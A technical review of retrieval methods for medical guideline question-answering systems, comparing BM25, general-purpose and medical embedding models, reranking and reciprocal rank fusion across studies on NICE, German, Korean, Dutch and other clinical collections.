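MedCPT did badly in *When Cases Get Rare*, the May 2026 benchmark of questions that guidelines do not cover. It is a known-item test with 639 physician-checked questions and a collection of 53,617 published case reports.

| Retriever | Type | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | General-purpose | 64.3% | 87.5% |
| BMRetriever-410M | Medical | 60.6% | 82.2% |
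| BM25 | Keyword | 56.0% | 79.3% |
| MedEmbed-large | Medical | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| MedCPT | Medical | 20.8% | 51.3% |

MedCPT's score is probably unfairly low. The benchmark lists the model as "MedCPT-Query-Encoder" with 109 million parameters, about half the size of the full retriever. This suggests that the researchers used the query encoder for the case reports too, instead of the article encoder. The questions also averaged 481 tokens, far longer than the searches MedCPT was trained on.

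The MedEmbed result is harder to dismiss, because MedEmbed has no separate article encoder that could have been left out. BGE had higher recall@1 than MedEmbed at all three sizes: 45.4% against 37.9% for the small models, 53.8% against 47.9% for the base models, and 64.3% against 50.4% for the large models. BMRetriever did much better than MedEmbed and beat every general-purpose model except BGE-large, so not all medical retrievers did poorly.

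The choice of retriever had less effect on the answers. With five retrieved reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 82.2% of questions correctly using BGE-large, 80.1% using BM25 and 79.0% using BMRetriever, compared with 56.0% without retrieval.

Medical training looked more useful for reranking. MedCPT's reranker raised recall@10 for all 14 dense retrievers, though only by a relative 0.2% for BGE-large. A general-purpose BGE reranker lowered recall@10 for all of them, in some cases by more than 40%, so it was probably a poor fit for such long questions. This comparison with only one general-purpose reranker, which performed badly, is weak evidence that medical rerankers are better in general.

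Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, compared retrievers on ten exam questions that their earlier systems had mostly answered wrongly. They combined the ten matching explanations from a review book into one source. BioBERT ranked the right explanation first for 4 questions, compared with 9 for GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose embedding model with 1.5 billion parameters.

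The full name of this BioBERT lists several datasets of sentence pairs, which indicates that the original model was trained further to compare sentences, but not to match questions to passages. Models in its family have only about 110 million parameters, so the comparison with GTE-Qwen2 can't separate the effect of size from that of training type. The result is also uncertain because there were only ten questions. GTE-Qwen2 succeeded on five that BioBERT failed, while BioBERT succeeded on none that GTE-Qwen2 failed, and an exact test on those five gives p = 0.06.

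When the answering model received only one passage, it was more accurate with better retrievers. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general-purpose language model, answered 8 of the 10 questions correctly with GTE-Qwen2, 6 with MedEmbed and 5 with BioBERT. With four passages, it answered 7, 8 and 7 correctly, probably because the weaker retrievers then included the right text more often.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran larger tests in which a small model, Llama-3-8B, answered questions with passages from an anaesthesia textbook. On a first set of 46 questions, MedEmbed reached 71.7% and Stella, a general-purpose embedding model, reached 65.2% with the same settings, a difference of three questions. On 350 questions, however, Stella gave the best result, raising accuracy from 50.29% without retrieval to 56.57%. The differences among the configurations, including the one without retrieval, were statistically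 significant in every group of settings except the one that used four retrieved passages (p = 0.06). But in direct comparisons, most retrieval configurations did not differ significantly from the model alone.

Some other studies favour MedCPT slightly. In *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, it had the highest accuracy on aged-care notes (94.00%), but the differences between embedding models were not statistically significant. In *MedDiscover*, it retrieved about as well as Ada, an older OpenAI embedding model.

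### Medical pretraining and training for retrieval

Khodadad and colleagues provide the best evidence on which kind of training matters. They tested 17 models, most of them about the size of BERT, on 12 medical retrieval tasks. These are the average nDCG@10 scores for some of them:

| Training text | Without contrastive training | With contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| General | BERT 0.08 | BGE-base 0.38, GTE-base 0.41 |
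| Medical | ClinicalBERT 0.05–0.06, BiomedBERT 0.13 | MedEmbed-base 0.39, MedTE 0.45 |

BiomedBERT is the current name of PubMedBERT. Contrastive training adds about 0.3 in either row, while medical text adds a few hundredths at most. The cleanest comparison is between GTE-base and MedTE, which is the same model after further contrastive training on about 2 million medical pairs. That training raised the score by 0.04. This gain is uncertain because scores varied widely between tasks and the training data and tests came from many of the same sources, although the team removed the test items from the training data. Adding a round of masked-word prediction before the contrastive training took much longer and brought no improvement.

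Contrastive training on medical text does not guarantee a good retriever either. BioSimCSE, a biomedical model trained this way, scored 0.27, below all the general-purpose models with contrastive training. Lan and colleagues further trained existing retrievers on 80,000 PubMed abstracts, measuring similarity by the subject headings that experts had assigned to each abstract. BGE-base improved from 0.529 to 0.543 on their four tasks, but BMRetriever-410M fell from 0.501 to 0.279. They attribute the fall to a conflict between the new training task and BMRetriever's original one.

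Developers of recent medical retrievers often start with a strong general model and train it further on medical examples. The German hospital team trained a multilingual embedding model on about 11 million question-answer pairs that a language model wrote from clinical documents. Khattab and colleagues trained separate copies of a general language model on medical and general data and merged their parameters. Their best merged model averaged 0.693 on seven medical tasks, against 0.682 for Promptriever, a general-purpose retriever of the same size.

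The benefit of training on medical examples probably depends on how unusual the text is. Averaged over all kinds of task, MedTE scored 0.61 on hospital notes and GTE-base scored 0.53, but on PubMed text GTE-base was slightly ahead, at 0.90 to 0.87. Guidelines are edited, published prose and resemble PubMed abstracts more than ward notes, so medical training may add little for them. A hospital would almost certainly get worse results searching its guidelines with ClinicalBERT than with a free general-purpose embedding model. MedTE or BMRetriever would be a reasonable candidate, but the hospital should test it against general-purpose models on its own guidelines.

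## The case for general-purpose embeddings, alone or combined with keyword search

General-purpose embedding models learn from larger and more varied collections of text than medical models do. Their supporters argue that this matters more than medical vocabulary. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*, point out that clinical sentences also contain many ordinary words that contribute a lot to the meaning. In "start the drug only after the scan", for example, the words "only after" matter as much as the name of the drug.

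To test this, they took 100 diagnoses from ICD-10-CM, the coding system that US hospitals use for billing, and had ChatGPT reword each one ten times. They then checked whether 19 free models could match each rewording to the original description. The best general model, from the company Jina, matched 84.0%, and the best clinical model, ClinicalBERT, matched 64.4%. The three best general models all matched 87 of the 1,000 rewordings that the three best clinical models all missed, such as "heart deterioration" for heart failure, while the three clinical models all matched only two that the three general models all missed.

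Much of that gap comes from the clinical models' lack of contrastive training, which teaches a model to match texts. General BERT also lacked it and scored 52.1%, about the same as BioBERT at 50.5%. Further training on matching examples from general web searches raised the score of PubMedBERT, a medical model, from 48.9% to 78.1%, though Jina's model and two other general models still did better.

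*CardioEmbed* similarly found that general models outperformed a medical one on cardiology text. Its base model, the large general-purpose Qwen3-8B, scored 93.83% before any medical training. The much smaller GTE-base scored 92.28%, and the medical model MedTE scored 83.66%, although Khodadad and colleagues had found MedTE better than GTE-base in their own tests. Cardiology training then raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5.77 points, but the resulting model scored only 0.20 on NFCorpus, the nutrition and health test on which BM25 scored 0.325. *CardioEmbed* attributes this low score to specialisation. The resulting model would be a poor choice for a hospital whose guidelines cover everything from asthma to stroke.

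### MPNet sentence encoders

MPNet (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is an older general-purpose network that many free embedding models build on. It is the same size as the standard BERT, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, but it learns to predict hidden words in a different way.

BERT's training hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, and BERT predicts each one independently of the other hidden tokens. If the last two words of "the task is sentence classification" are hidden, BERT predicts both from "the task is ___ ___", so its prediction of the first can't help with the second.

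XLNet, an earlier attempt to fix this, predicts the hidden words one at a time in a random order. After predicting "sentence", it can use that word to predict "classification". But its input doesn't include the positions of words it has yet to predict, so when it predicts "sentence", it has no information about how many words are missing.

MPNet also predicts the words one after another, but it keeps the blanks. For this example, BERT and MPNet learn by maximising these sums:

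BERT: log P(sentence | the task is ___ ___) + log P(classification | the task is ___ ___)

MPNet: log P(sentence | the task is ___ ___) + log P(classification | the task is sentence ___)

On average, BERT predicts a hidden token from 85% of the tokens and all of the positions. XLNet uses 92.5% of each, and MPNet uses 92.5% of the tokens and all of the positions. XLNet and MPNet use an extra 7.5% of the tokens because they predict the hidden 15% in sequence, and on average half of those come before the one being predicted.

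MPNet averaged 87.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.1 for BERT and 86.4 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. The comparison with RoBERTa is fairer because both models trained on the same 160 gigabytes of text. However, GLUE does not test retrieval.

Further training on sentence pairs turns MPNet into a retriever. The best-known MPNet retriever is all-mpnet-base-v2, from the Sentence Transformers project. It averages its token vectors to produce one embedding of 768 numbers, according to Replicate's *all-mpnet-base-v2*. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, it gives the best quality in a family of models trained on more than a billion pairs, about four times as many as MedCPT was trained on. The smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2, from the same family, is five times faster.

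The main drawback of *all-mpnet-base-v2* for guidelines is its limit on text length. By default, it cuts off everything after 384 tokens, according to its Hugging Face model card. A 600-token chunk, the maximum in the NICE study, would lose more than a third of its text, possibly including an exception or threshold. The model is better suited to collections with one short recommendation per chunk.

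Few studies have tried MPNet on guidelines. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reliability*, tested a related multilingual model on diabetes guidelines. Its recall@5 was 0.604 on the American guideline and 0.469 on the Korean one, while BM25 reached 0.854 and 0.551. The English all-mpnet-base-v2 might do better on English text, but neither the NICE study nor the German one included it. MPNet was a sensible default in 2021, but there is now little reason to choose it over newer free models.

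### Newer models and what they cost to use

The BGE models, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are free and come in several sizes. One of them, bge-m3, came within four points of BM25 in the German study. The Qwen3-Embedding models are also free. Alibaba built them from a large language model instead of a small BERT-type network. OpenAI and Voyage AI sell access to their embedding models.

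| Model | Access | Numbers per embedding | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Free | 768 | 384 |
| BGE-base | Free | 768 | 512 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Free | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Voyage-3-Large | Paid | 2,048 | 32,000 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Paid | 3,072 | 8,191 |

Longer embeddings can record more detail, but they do not guarantee better retrieval. On the NICE guidelines, OpenAI's embeddings, with 3,072 numbers each, had lower recall than Qwen's, with 1,024. Storage is hardly an issue, since the OpenAI embeddings of all 10,195 NICE chunks would take up about 125 megabytes at four bytes per number. An input limit of 32,000 tokens doesn't help a system whose chunks are at most 600 tokens long, though it would let an operator embed whole sections.

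Price is a weak reason to avoid commercial embeddings. Lewis and colleagues estimated that one question to their system cost about 1.6 US cents, 97% of it for the language model. Embedding the question cost less than 0.002 cents. At the same rate, embedding the entire NICE collection would cost about 92 cents.

Privacy is a better argument. The guidelines are public, but a doctor may type a patient's details into the question. Lewis and colleagues warn that sending these to an outside company would break data-protection law unless the company had signed a compliance agreement, and they recommend running free models inside the hospital's network. The reranker and the language model also receive the question, so they have to run inside the network too.

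Commercial models can also change. Embeddings from two models are not comparable, even if both are 3,072 numbers long, because each model maps text to numbers differently. If a company altered a model without renaming it, the system would compare question embeddings from the new version with chunk embeddings from the old one, and its results would get worse without any error message. Companies usually give a new model a new name, but they also retire old ones, which forces customers to embed their collections again and repeat their accuracy tests. A hospital can keep a downloaded model unchanged indefinitely. If it uses a commercial one, it should regularly rerun a fixed set of test questions.

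### The NICE study

Lewis and colleagues ran the largest test of these models on guidelines. In July 2025 they downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE, kept the 300 full guidelines and divided them into 10,195 chunks. They left out sections such as lists of committee members and had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, write one question for each remaining chunk. They instructed it to write questions that a health professional or patient would realistically use. The team used 15% of the resulting 9,296 questions to tune BM25 and tested every retriever on the other 7,901.

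BM25 finished well behind, even though the test was fair to it. The software removed common words, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and searched for the best settings, which were k₁ = 1.7 and b = 0.83.

| Retriever | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-3-Large | 0.718 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.826 |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.665 | 0.943 | 0.978 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.653 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.776 |
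| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.615 | 0.924 | 0.970 | 0.749 |
| BM25 | 0.482 | 0.806 | 0.887 | 0.625 |

When each retriever returned five chunks, Voyage-3-Large missed the correct one for about 300 questions and BM25 missed it for about 1,530. Across so many questions, a gap that large cannot be due to chance. BM25 also ranked one correct chunk 9,908th, close to the bottom of the collection, whereas Voyage-3-Large never ranked one lower than 251st.

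How the team produced the questions is unlikely to explain the result, because questions written from the chunks tend to favour BM25. Like other known-item tests, this one has a weakness: it counts a retriever as wrong when it returns a different chunk that answers the question equally well. Lewis and colleagues found that when a correct chunk ranked low, the question was usually too vague, which may explain why recall@1 is so much lower than recall@5 for every model.

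The Qwen result matters most to hospitals that want to keep their questions private. Qwen's smallest embedding model, which is free, slightly outperformed OpenAI's best and came within three points of Voyage-3-Large at recall@5. Lewis and colleagues expect the larger Qwen models to do better.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Lewis and colleagues also combined retrievers, using a rank-based method from 2009 called reciprocal rank fusion:

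score(d) = Σ wₘ / (k + rankₘ(d))

The sum runs over the retrievers, where rankₘ(d) is the position retriever m gives passage d, and wₘ is that retriever's weight, which is 1 in the basic version. The constant k, often 60, controls how much a top position adds to the sum and is unrelated to the k in recall@k.

Suppose BM25 and an embedding model both rank passage A 3rd, while one of them ranks passage B 1st and the other ranks it 8th. With k at 60, A scores 1/63 + 1/63, or 0.0317, and B scores 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311, so A comes first. With k at 0, B would come first, with a score of 1.13 to A's 0.67. A larger k therefore favors passages on which the retrievers agree over passages that only one of them ranks first.

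*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) used the method to merge BM25 with MedCPT, and in a second version added two more dense retrievers. Lewis and colleagues set k to 40 and gave Voyage-3-Large five times the weight of BM25.

Even at that ratio, BM25 can change which passage comes first. Suppose Voyage ranks the correct chunk 1st and a similar one 2nd, while BM25 ranks them 7th and 1st. The correct chunk scores 5/41 + 1/47, or 0.1432, and the other scores 5/42 + 1/41, or 0.1434. The wrong chunk comes first because neighbouring ranks get nearly the same score when k is 40.

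### How a reranker works

An embedding model condenses each chunk before anyone asks a question, so it may lose details that turn out to matter. A reranker, also called a cross-encoder, takes the question and the chunk joined as one text. In every layer, the network adjusts each token's vector using all the others, so the "25" in a question about kidney function can affect how the network represents "20 to 30" in the chunk. The last step turns the result into a single score.

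The network cannot compute anything in advance, so scoring every chunk for all 7,901 questions would have meant processing about 80 million question-chunk pairs. Lewis and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they reranked only the first 15 chunks for each question, using two commercial rerankers from Voyage AI.

| Retrieval method | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Recall@15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
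| Voyage-3-Large alone | 0.718 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| With OpenAI large | 0.707 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| With BM25 | 0.699 | 0.960 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| With BM25, then Reranker-2-Lite | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| With BM25, then Reranker-2 | 0.810 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

Adding BM25 lowered recall@1 by 1.9 points and raised recall@10 by 0.4. The full reranker then raised recall@1 by 11.1 points. Recall@15 stayed the same because a reranker only reorders the 15 chunks.

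Lewis and colleagues did not test the reranker on Voyage-3-Large alone, so the table doesn't show how much BM25 contributed to the best result. It probably contributed very little, because without it the first 15 chunks would still have included the right one for 99.3% of questions, 0.2 percentage points less. The gain at the top of the list almost certainly came from the reranker.

The study's abstract also understates the final system's performance. It reports an MRR of 0.814 next to a recall@1 of 81%, but the MRR is for the combination before reranking. The recall figures imply that the MRR after reranking was between about 0.85 and 0.90.

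### The answers in the NICE study

For the second half of the study, the team put together 70 questions with reference answers, each taken from a single guideline. The best retrieval method supplied ten chunks per question. GPT-4.1-Mini then judged the answers using the *RAGAS* (2023) framework for assessing systems with retrieval. One of its measures is faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that follow from a given text. *RAGAS* describes such measures as proxies for correctness.

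| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | Faithfulness with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.348 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.596 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.589 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.566 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.550 | 0.983 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.883 when it could search the NICE website instead. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, scored 0.430 without retrieval.

The column of faithfulness scores for models without retrieval is hard to interpret because Lewis and colleagues never state which text the judge checked those models' claims against. For models with retrieval, the judge used the retrieved chunks. The other models had no chunks, so Lewis and colleagues left out two other scores that depend on them. If the judge used the matching section of the guideline instead, a model would have lost marks for any true statement that wasn't in that section. So o4-mini's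 0.348 does not mean that 65% of its claims were false. The models with retrieval also had an advantage by design, since they were told to use only the text the judge would check them against.

Only three answers kept o4-mini from a perfect score with retrieval. The judge wrongly marked one down because the layout of a thyroid recommendation made a sentence appear to apply only to children. The other two contain small errors. In one, the model wrote "offer" mirror therapy after a stroke, where NICE says "consider". In the other, it put a step before bladder surgery that NICE recommends afterwards.

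Seven NHS clinicians then scored the answers from two of the models with retrieval, giving 1 for a complete answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Average per clinician, out of 70 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 67.6 (96.6%) | 69.1 (98.7%) |
| Partial answers | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe answers | 3.0 | 1.0 |

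Most of the unsafe answers omitted information, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores don't measure this, because an answer can leave out half of a recommendation and still contain only supported claims. This is why o4-mini had the highest faithfulness score but three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1.

These results are very good, but they do not show how much retrieval improved accuracy, because the clinicians did not score any answers produced without it. The questions also favoured the system, since each was answered in a single guideline and the team did not systematically test questions that NICE does not answer.

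### Diabetes guidelines in Korean and English

Lee and colleagues compared 11 embedding models with BM25 on the 2023 guidelines of the Korean and American diabetes associations. They cut the text into chunks of 1,000 characters and had GPT-4o write question-and-answer pairs from them. A panel of diabetes specialists kept only the pairs that every member approved. The tests probably had only 48 questions for the American guideline and 49 for the Korean one, because all the recall scores are multiples of 1/48 and 1/49 respectively.

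| Retriever | Recall@5, American | Recall@5, Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Upstage Solar Embedding-1-large | 0.958 | 0.837 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.958 | 0.694 |
| GTE multilingual-base | 0.896 | 0.776 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.875 | 0.694 |
| BM25 (English word stems) | 0.854 | 0.551 |
| BM25 (Korean word splitter) | 0.792 | 0.531 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.604 | 0.469 |
| KoSimCSE (Korean only) | 0.396 | 0.408 |

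On the American guideline, the best embedding models beat BM25 by five questions, which could be chance. On the Korean one, the model from the Korean company Upstage beat it by 14 questions, which is more convincing. Models trained only on Korean did badly even on Korean text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a broad grasp of language may be more useful than specialisation. Newer and better training could also explain the result, since the models differ in much more than their languages.

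The study's MRR figures for embedding models are unusable. For OpenAI's large model on the American guideline, MRR falls from 0.583 with one result to 0.020 with 50. That is impossible if the results are in the right order, because retrieving more results cannot worsen the rank of a passage already found. A passage in last place out of 50 scores 1/50, or 0.020, so the software probably listed the results from worst to best. Recall is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the order of the retrieved results.

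Lee and colleagues then built a combined retriever for each guideline. They pooled the first result from OpenAI's large model with the first ten from BM25 for the American guideline, and three results from Upstage's model with 50 from BM25 for the Korean one. They conclude that combining the methods improves coverage while maintaining precision, but give no scores for either combination.

Their tables suggest there was little to gain from the combination. On the American guideline, OpenAI's model alone found the right chunk among ten results for 97.9% of questions, and Upstage's found it for all of them. The combination would use up to 11 chunks. On the Korean guideline, Upstage's model alone found every correct chunk within 50 results. The combination would use up to 53, which is far more text than most systems give the language model.

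### Dutch guidelines for general practice

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Creating a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Pipeline*, Bindt (2026) tested fusion on the Dutch College of General Practitioners' more than 100 guidelines, each with roughly 250 chunks. Bindt combined Google's gemini-embedding-2 with a version of BM25 that gives extra weight to words in headings.

The thesis is useful because it varies the wording of the questions. A direct question uses the guideline's own terms, such as the Dutch for "physical examination" and "asthma in adults". A synonym question replaces these with phrases like "physical evaluation" and "asthma in someone older than 18". A descriptive question is phrased the way a doctor might talk about a patient, such as asking what to examine when an older person comes in for the first time with suspected asthma.

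Bindt expected BM25 to contribute most on the direct questions, but the embedding model beat it on all three kinds of question. This is evidence against keyword search having a natural advantage when doctors use the guideline's vocabulary, at least compared with a 2026 embedding model.

Combined search beat the embedding model only when it could return enough chunks. It found 86% of the required chunks with a limit of 26 and all of them with a limit of 44. But Bindt raised the limit only for the combined search, so some of its advantage may come from returning more chunks. Bindt also chose the limit using the same questions that produced the scores. The result is encouraging, but it needs repeating with equal limits and new questions.

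A small test checked the system's answers to ten questions. For four of them, the system had no valid text to work from, but the language model answered all four anyway when its prompt had no special instructions. When the prompt told it to use only the guidelines, it refused to answer all four. It answered the other six correctly with either prompt.

### When fusion helps

Combining an embedding model with BM25 can help only if they miss different questions. For instance, the embedding model might confuse similar drugs, while BM25 might fail on lay terms. Merging their results would not help with questions that both miss, as might happen when the answer is in an unreadable table.

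A weak retriever harms the combined ranking most when both retrievers have equal weight. With k at 60, a passage that the better retriever ranks first and the weaker one does not return scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that both rank 61st scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and so ranks higher. Cutting each list after its first 10 or 20 results prevents this extreme case, but a mediocre passage that appears in both lists can still outrank an excellent one that appears in only one.

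Whether adding BM25 helps also depends on how many chunks the language model receives. In the NICE study, adding BM25 put the right chunk among the first ten for about 30 more questions but removed it from first place for about 150. This helps slightly if the model receives ten chunks and hurts if it receives only one. A reranker strengthens the case for adding BM25 because it can correct the order of the combined results.

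BM25 probably deserves more weight on the German guidelines, where Vach and colleagues found that it matched the best embedding models. They did not test combining the two, which would have been useful because fusion can help most when neither retriever is clearly better.

Hybrid search may improve answers only slightly, if at all. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compared BM25, MedCPT and a hybrid search using several language models and sources of text. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average score for word overlap with reference answers was 22.14 for the hybrid search, 22.20 for MedCPT and 21.76 for BM25. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a wrong dose may change only one word, but these scores show no large difference between hybrid search and the other two methods.

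To test the weights, a hospital can run both searches once on a few hundred of its doctors' questions, save the results and recalculate the fused ranking for any ratio. The trial should include a weight of zero for BM25, so that it also tests embeddings alone. On the NICE guidelines, embeddings alone would have given the highest recall@1 of any method without a reranker.

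## Why studies rank the retrievers differently

BM25 ranked first on the German neurovascular guidelines and last on the NICE guidelines, although its recall@5 was almost the same on both. The ranking reversed because the embedding models scored higher on NICE. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the only embedding model in both studies, was 7.3 points behind BM25 on the German text and 11.8 points ahead on NICE.

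| | German study | NICE study |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 2 | 300 |
| Chunks | 770 | 10,195 |
| Where the text was split | At sentence ends, up to a size limit | At headings, then by size |
| Preparation of BM25 | None described | Cleaned text, tuned settings |
| Writer of the questions | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4.1-Nano |

### What differed between the two guideline studies

Text cleaning and tuning can't explain the reversal, because BM25 had the better preparation in the study where it lost. BM25's settings also matter little. In *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Yngve Mikkelsen tried 16 combinations of k₁ and b on patient documents, and BM25's score changed by at most 0.038. How software splits text into words could matter more in German, which has long compounds, but the evidence from Korean is mixed. In the diabetes study by Lee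 and colleagues, a splitter built for Korean put the right chunk first for 15 of 49 questions, compared with 12 for an English one, but the English one found more within the first ten results (34 against 31). In any case, a better splitter for German would have widened BM25's lead.

The choice of embedding model affects the size of the gap between embedding models and BM25 more than its direction. OpenAI's model was tested in both studies, and it ranked above BM25 in one and below it in the other. Voyage-3-Large, the best model on the NICE guidelines, might have beaten BM25 on the German guidelines too, but Vach and colleagues did not test it.

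The number of chunks would also suggest the opposite result. A larger collection gives every retriever more chances to retrieve the wrong chunk, yet OpenAI's model did better on the collection that was 13 times larger. Size also seems to have little effect on rankings. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, 2026) compared eight embedding models on 100 patient documents and again on 400 or 500, and their order barely changed (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 means the same order). In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, BM25 led dense retrieval by 10 to 15 points on company documents both before and after the collection roughly doubled.

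The similarity of the chunks may matter more than their number. NICE guidelines averaged about 34 chunks each, and the two German ones averaged 385. Identifying a question as being about stroke rules out nearly all of the NICE collection but leaves 280 stroke chunks in the German guidelines. Embeddings can be poor at distinguishing passages on the same topic, so the German guidelines could have hurt their performance more than BM25's. Nobody has tested this, but one way would be to search only a few long NICE guidelines on related diseases.

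Where each team split the text could also have affected the rankings. Splitting at sentence ends can separate a recommendation from the heading that names the disease or the patients. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, the system retrieved the right text for 10 of 10 questions from an anaesthesia textbook split by meaning, and for 8 of 10 from the same textbook split by size. In the nose-surgery comparison, *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, the best method split the text by meaning and added short headings, and it produced fully accurate answers half the time. Both tests are small, and neither shows whether bad splitting hurts embeddings more than BM25.

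Language is a better-supported explanation. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used 650 questions to search 24,812 Greek medical passages. BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.660, while the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding scored between 0.470 and 0.612. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest, although it had beaten BM25 by almost 13 points at recall@5 on NICE. Training on about 66,000 mostly Greek examples raised an Nvidia embedding model's score from 0.159 to 0.687, slightly above BM25, though its lead over BM25 could be due to chance.

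German is much more common than Greek in the text that models learn from, so the penalty for German should be smaller. The Korean results also suggest that language doesn't explain all the differences in ranking. OpenAI's large model scored 26 points lower on the Korean diabetes guideline than on the American one, but BM25's score fell by at least as much and was still lower than the OpenAI model's.

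The test language matters most for models trained on only one language. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers in six languages in *MMed-Bench-IR* and found that biomedical encoders with an nDCG@10 of 0.818 in English dropped to 0.056 in Japanese. BM25 also did badly in Japanese, but the team had it split text at spaces, which Japanese and Chinese do not put between words.

The wording of the questions is harder to compare. Language models wrote both sets from the chunks, but Lewis and colleagues asked for the "natural medical terminology" of real users, so their questions may copy less. Neither team reports how many words the questions shared with their chunks. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* suggests checking how often BM25 ranks a correct passage first. BM25 did so for 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, which people wrote, and for 48.2% of those on NICE. Matching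 words was therefore enough for nearly half of the NICE questions. The German study reports only recall@5, so the same check isn't possible there.

Language and the similarity of the chunks therefore seem the most likely causes, and the wording may also contribute. A team could test the effect of language by translating the German chunks and questions into English and rerunning the same retrievers. If OpenAI's model then outperformed BM25, language would be the main reason.

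### The factorial study

When two studies differ in six ways, comparing them cannot show which difference caused their results to differ. A factorial study can separate the causes because it tests every combination of several factors. The largest factorial study on clinical text, Mikkelsen's, used patient documents rather than guidelines: 500 dictated medical transcriptions from 40 specialties, 500 published case reports and 500 fictional notes generated by a language model.

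Each document supplied two queries. The keyword query was three to six terms from the document, such as "Cardiology Dyspnea Hypertension HbA1c". The natural-language query was usually the document's first one or two sentences, word for word. Mikkelsen indexed the documents in four ways: whole, by section, in 512-token pieces and in 256-token pieces. Ten embedding models and two variants gave 12 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 combinations. BM25 searched only whole documents, which added six more. The main measure was MRR@10, which works like MRR but scores zero for a document ranked below tenth.

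The analysis measures how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on case reports and 0.4 on notes, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.20. Replacing each score with the average for its document type (0.7 or 0.3) gives squared distances that add up to 0.16, so document type explains 80% of the variation and the choice of model explains the other 20%.

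| Factor | Share of variation in MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | 40.8% |
| Document type | 24.6% |
| Query format | 19.2% |
| Document type and query format combined | 5.2% |
| Model and document type combined | 4.0% |
| Model and query format combined | 2.9% |
| Chunking | 0.2% |

The "combined" rows are interactions. They measure, for example, how much better a model does on one type of document than its average score and the difficulty of those documents would predict. Smaller interactions and unexplained variation make up the rest.

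Mikkelsen emphasises that document type, query format and their interaction explain 49.0% of the variation, slightly more than the model and its interactions. This helps with predicting a score but is less useful for choosing a retriever. In the example above, document type explains 80% of the variation, but model A still scores higher on both types. Only the interactions involving the model can change the ranking, and they explain about 7% of the variation.

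The model's 40.8% also depends on which models took part. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, whose embeddings crowd together, and Phi-3-mini, a general language model, were never trained for retrieval and did very badly. These are the scores for keyword queries on whole documents:

| Retriever | Transcriptions | Case reports | Invented notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
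| BGE-base | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| Nomic without its query prefix | 0.746 | 0.399 | 0.314 |
| GTE-base | 0.730 | 0.413 | 0.219 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.711 | 0.410 | 0.273 |
| BM25 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
| MedCPT | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD-2023 | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| E5-Mistral-7B, average of tokens | 0.344 | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
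| BioBERT | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| E5-Mistral-7B, last token | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.042 |

BM25 trailed all the general-purpose retrievers of ordinary size on transcriptions but led every embedding model by more than 0.3 on case reports. So changing the documents can reverse the ranking even when the language, software and query method stay the same. A hospital that tested only on transcriptions would have picked Nomic without learning that BM25 does much better on case reports.

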